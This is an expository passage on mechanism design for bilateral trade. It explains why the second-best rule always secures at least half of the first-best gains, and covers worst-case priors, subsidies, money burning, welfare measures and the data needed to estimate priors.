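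The next step removes the buyer's prior. Suppose an adversary chooses it to make the bracket as small as possible compared with half of the first best. By the minimax theorem, the designer does no worse by choosing the rule before the adversary moves. The designer then needs a single rule that works for every buyer prior. For a given rule, the bracket minus half of the first best is an average over buyer values of

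$$H(b) = \sum_{s<b} f_S(s)\left[(b-s)\left((1+\lambda)x(s,b)-\tfrac12\right) - \lambda\!\!\sum_{s<s'<b}\!\! x(s',b) - \lambda\!\!\sum_{s<b'<b}\!\! x(s,b')\right],$$

where $f_S(s)$ is the probability of the seller's value $s$ and all values are whole numbers. The buyer's probabilities do not appear in $H(b)$. Since the adversary could put all the probability on a single value, the rule works for every prior exactly when $H(b) \ge 0$ for every $b$.

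The first part of the formula compares the target with the gains from sales to a buyer with value $b$. The two sums are the information rents of the sellers and of this buyer. The buyer's rent depends on sales to buyers with lower values, so each such sale makes the inequalities for higher values harder to satisfy.

Liu and colleagues therefore build the rule in order of increasing $b$ and add no more trade than necessary. For each buyer value, they start with the trade probabilities from the previous one. If $H(b)$ is negative, they raise the probability of trade with the lowest-value seller until $H(b)$ reaches zero. If that probability reaches 1 first, they move on to the seller with the next-lowest value. In their example, $\lambda = 1$ and the seller's value is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

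| Buyer's value | $H(b)$ after copying | New chance of trade with seller 0 | New chance of trade with seller 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.050 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.125 | 0.563 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.244 | 0.969 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.403 | 1 | 0.344 |

The construction would fail if it ran out of sellers or reached a seller with whom more trade could not raise $H(b)$. The hard part of the proof is showing that this never happens. Once a step ends with $H(b) = 0$, the later steps depend only on the trade probability of the last seller reached and the ratios $F_S(s-1)/f_S(s)$ for that seller and those above. If the construction could fail, there would be a shortest list of ratios for which it did. Liu and colleagues delete the first positive ratio from that list. They show that, with the shorter list, the construction either fails as well or reaches a position from which the remaining steps are at least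 as hard, so that it fails later. Either way, it fails for a list shorter than the shortest one, which is a contradiction.

The number one half comes from an extreme case in which all sellers with positive values have the same partly corrected value. The construction then requires the lowest-value seller to trade with a probability equal to the target share times a factor that approaches 2 as $\lambda$ grows but never reaches it. This probability stays below 1 when the target is one half, but would exceed 1 for large enough $\lambda$ if the target were any higher. At $\lambda=1$ the factor is $\pi/2$, which Jo used to derive the $1/\pi$ guarantee for the random-offerer mechanism.

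### Priors under which almost half is lost

Liu and colleagues also found priors for which the second best comes as close to one half as one likes. With values between 0 and 1, a small number $a>0$ and an exponent $\alpha<1$, their priors are

$$F_S(s) = \left(\frac{a}{a+1-s}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad 1-F_B(b) = \left(\frac{a}{a+b}\right)^{\alpha}$$

for $s>0$ and $b<1$. The remaining probability falls on $s=0$ and $b=1$. Most sellers have values near 1 and most buyers have values near 0.

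Every buyer with a value below 1 has a negative virtual value, and every seller with a value above 0 has a virtual value above 1. Therefore, only a sale between a seller with value 0 and a buyer with value 1 adds to the budget surplus. That sale creates a gain of 1 and brings in 1, and this money has to cover the deficits from all the other sales.

When $a$ is very small, a sale between a seller with value 0 and a buyer with value $b<1$ creates a gain of $b$ and costs the budget about $b(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.9$, each unit of gain costs a ninth of a unit of money. The same ratio holds for sales between a buyer with value 1 and a seller with a value above 0. Any other sale costs the budget more than 1 for a gain of less than 1, so the best rule leaves it out. Amounts in the table are in units of the expected gain from the sale that brings in money, with $a$ close to zero.

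| Sale ($\alpha = 0.9$) | First-best gains | Second-best gains |
|---|---|---|
| $s=0$ and $b=1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $s=0$ and $b<1$ | 9 | 4.5 |
| $s>0$ and $b=1$ | 9 | 4.5 |
| $s>0$ and $b<1$ | 0.7 | 0 |
| Total | 19.7 | 10 |

The single unit of money pays for nine units of gains, but eighteen are available at that cost. The second best is 50.7% of the first best, and the share falls towards 50% as $\alpha$ approaches 1. The rule gives up every sale in the fourth row, but most of the loss comes from the second and third rows, where it excludes the sales with the smallest gains.

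The order of the limits matters. If $\alpha$ is exactly 1, the sales in the second and third rows cost almost nothing, and the second best approaches the first best as $a$ shrinks.

### Larger markets, outside money and milder priors

Bei and colleagues proved that the guarantee of one half also holds in larger markets where each buyer wants one object, each seller has one, and only some pairs or combinations of pairs may trade. They did this by shrinking the region of worthwhile sales for each pair of traders, the method that Bei, Wu and Zhou later adapted for the random-offerer mechanism. In *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets*, Liu, Qin and Wang (2026) showed that any second-best guarantee that holds for one buyer and one seller under every pair of independent priors also holds in such markets, so competition between possible trades does not make the worst case worse.

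Bei and colleagues also calculated how much a subsidy raises the guarantee. If an outsider covers an expected deficit of up to 1% of the first-best gains, the guaranteed share rises from 50% to 56.6%, and with 10% it rises to about 73.5%. The first units of subsidy raise the guarantee most because, in the worst cases, each one can produce many units of gains. Only a subsidy equal to the entire first-best gains guarantees full efficiency under every prior, and efficient trade in the uniform example requires a subsidy of that same size.

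Restrictions on the priors also raise the guarantee. Economists often assume a monotone hazard rate, which means that $f_B(b)/(1-F_B(b))$ never falls as $b$ rises. Uniform, normal and exponential distributions meet this condition. When the buyer's prior meets it and the seller's prior can be anything, earlier results by Fei and by Blumrosen and Mizrahi placed the worst case between 58.2% and 73.6%. Liu, Qin and Wang found that it is 72.5%, so the exponential example, at 73.6%, is close to the worst case.

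They also solved the case in which the buyer has only two possible values. If the seller also has two, the second best is always at least $8/9$ (88.9%) of the first best. Schottmüller's search of a grid of such priors had found a minimum of 89.2%. The guarantee falls to 84.4% if the seller has three possible values, and approaches 80% as the number grows. The same figures hold if the seller has two possible values and the buyer has more.

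### Burning money

The guarantee of one half applies to mechanisms in which honesty need only be optimal on average. If a mechanism must make honesty a dominant strategy, never make a trader lose, and balance the budget for every pair of reports, it can only be a posted price. Posted prices guarantee no fixed share of the gains, as the exponential example shows.

One way to relax these requirements is to let the mechanism collect more from the buyer than it pays the seller and destroy the difference. Manea and Maskin show that this brings no benefit when honesty need only be optimal on average, and Drexl and Kleiner show the same when honesty must be a dominant strategy and lotteries are not allowed.

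*The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* shows that, for some independent priors, a dominant-strategy mechanism that uses lotteries and burns money makes each trader better off than any posted price does. Even after subtracting the money burned, the improvement can be by an arbitrarily large factor.

Suppose that some worthwhile sales occur at low values and others at high values. A single price can serve only one group. A rule without lotteries that served both groups would also have to let the lowest-value seller trade with the highest-value buyer, and that buyer would pay less than the seller received. If the sales in each group take place with a probability below 1, the traders' rents are smaller and the mechanism can avoid this deficit. It then burns money at pairs of values between the two groups.

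The same paper proves that even these mechanisms guarantee no fixed share of the first-best gains, whether or not the burned money counts as a gain. The difficulty is that they must avoid a deficit for every pair of reports. If the budget only has to balance on average, the equivalence theorem of Gershkov and colleagues extends the guarantee of one half to dominant strategies.

### Gains from trade and total welfare

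Some papers report guarantees that look much better because they measure total welfare, which is the object's average value to whoever ends up with it, including a seller who keeps it. In the uniform example, total welfare is $2/3$ under the efficient rule and $1/2$ if nobody ever trades.

| Rule (uniform example) | Share of first-best gains | Share of first-best welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Second best | 84% | 96% |
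| Best posted price | 75% | 94% |
| No trade | 0% | 75% |

A rule that guarantees a share of the gains also guarantees that share of welfare, but the converse is false. In the exponential example with $T=20$, the average seller values the object at about 19 and the first-best gains are about 0.00000004, so a rule that never trades achieves almost all of the welfare but none of the gains.

Posted prices can therefore guarantee a fixed share of first-best welfare, though not of the gains from trade. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade*, proved that the best posted price always secures at least 73.8% of first-best welfare and that no higher guarantee is possible with posted prices. Tao Jiang, Minbo Gao and Shaowei Cai independently found the same number. Shahar Dobzinski and Ariel Shaulker obtained a guarantee of 74.6% with a mechanism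 in which the buyer makes an offer subject to a reserve price.

Lin and colleagues also connect the two measures. Let $\kappa$ be the first-best gains divided by the object's average value to the seller. When $\kappa$ is small, the best posted price may achieve only about $2/\log(1/\kappa)$ of the gains. In the exponential example, $\log(1/\kappa)$ is close to $T$, so the share of $2/T$ is about as low as possible for gains of that size.

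### Rare sales and ordinary markets

The worst losses occur under priors where the buyer and seller can almost never gain by trading. In the exponential example with $T=20$, only about one pair in 23 million can gain. In the family of priors that brings the second best down to one half of the first best, $\alpha=0.9$ and $a=10^{-20}$ give a second best of about 51%, but fewer than one pair in $10^{17}$ can gain by trading. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $a=0.01$, about one pair in five can gain, and the second best is 71%.

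McAfee had noticed the same pattern with ordinary exponential distributions, under which both low-value buyers and low-value sellers are common. If the two means are equal, the second best is 85% of the first best and the best posted price achieves 74%. If the seller's mean is far above the buyer's, so that worthwhile sales are rare, these shares fall to about 80% and 59%. McAfee concluded that private information tends to destroy the largest share of the gains when there is little to gain.

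A worst-case bound is therefore a poor guide to the loss in a typical market, which depends on how the traders' values are distributed. The bound also applies to the best rule for known priors. Actual bargaining may do worse than that rule if the traders play a less efficient equilibrium, or better if they are more honest than is profitable.

An organizer who wants to use the second-best rule must first estimate the priors. Shi, Liu and Wan (2026), in *Sample Complexity of the Second-Best Bilateral Trade*, found that when virtual values are increasing and values lie between 0 and $h$, coming within $\varepsilon$ of the second-best gains requires roughly $h^2/\varepsilon^2$ observations of each side's values, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The main difficulty is avoiding a deficit. A smaller sample may not be enough to tell two pairs of priors apart, and a rule that is nearly optimal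 for one pair may run a deficit under the other. The paper's algorithm therefore chooses a rule that leaves a small surplus in the observed data, which makes an expected deficit under the true priors very unlikely.

Securing a given percentage of the second-best gains takes more data when those gains are small. The number of observations needed grows in proportion to $h$ divided by the second-best gains, because a sample rarely includes the few traders whose values determine which rules balance the budget.
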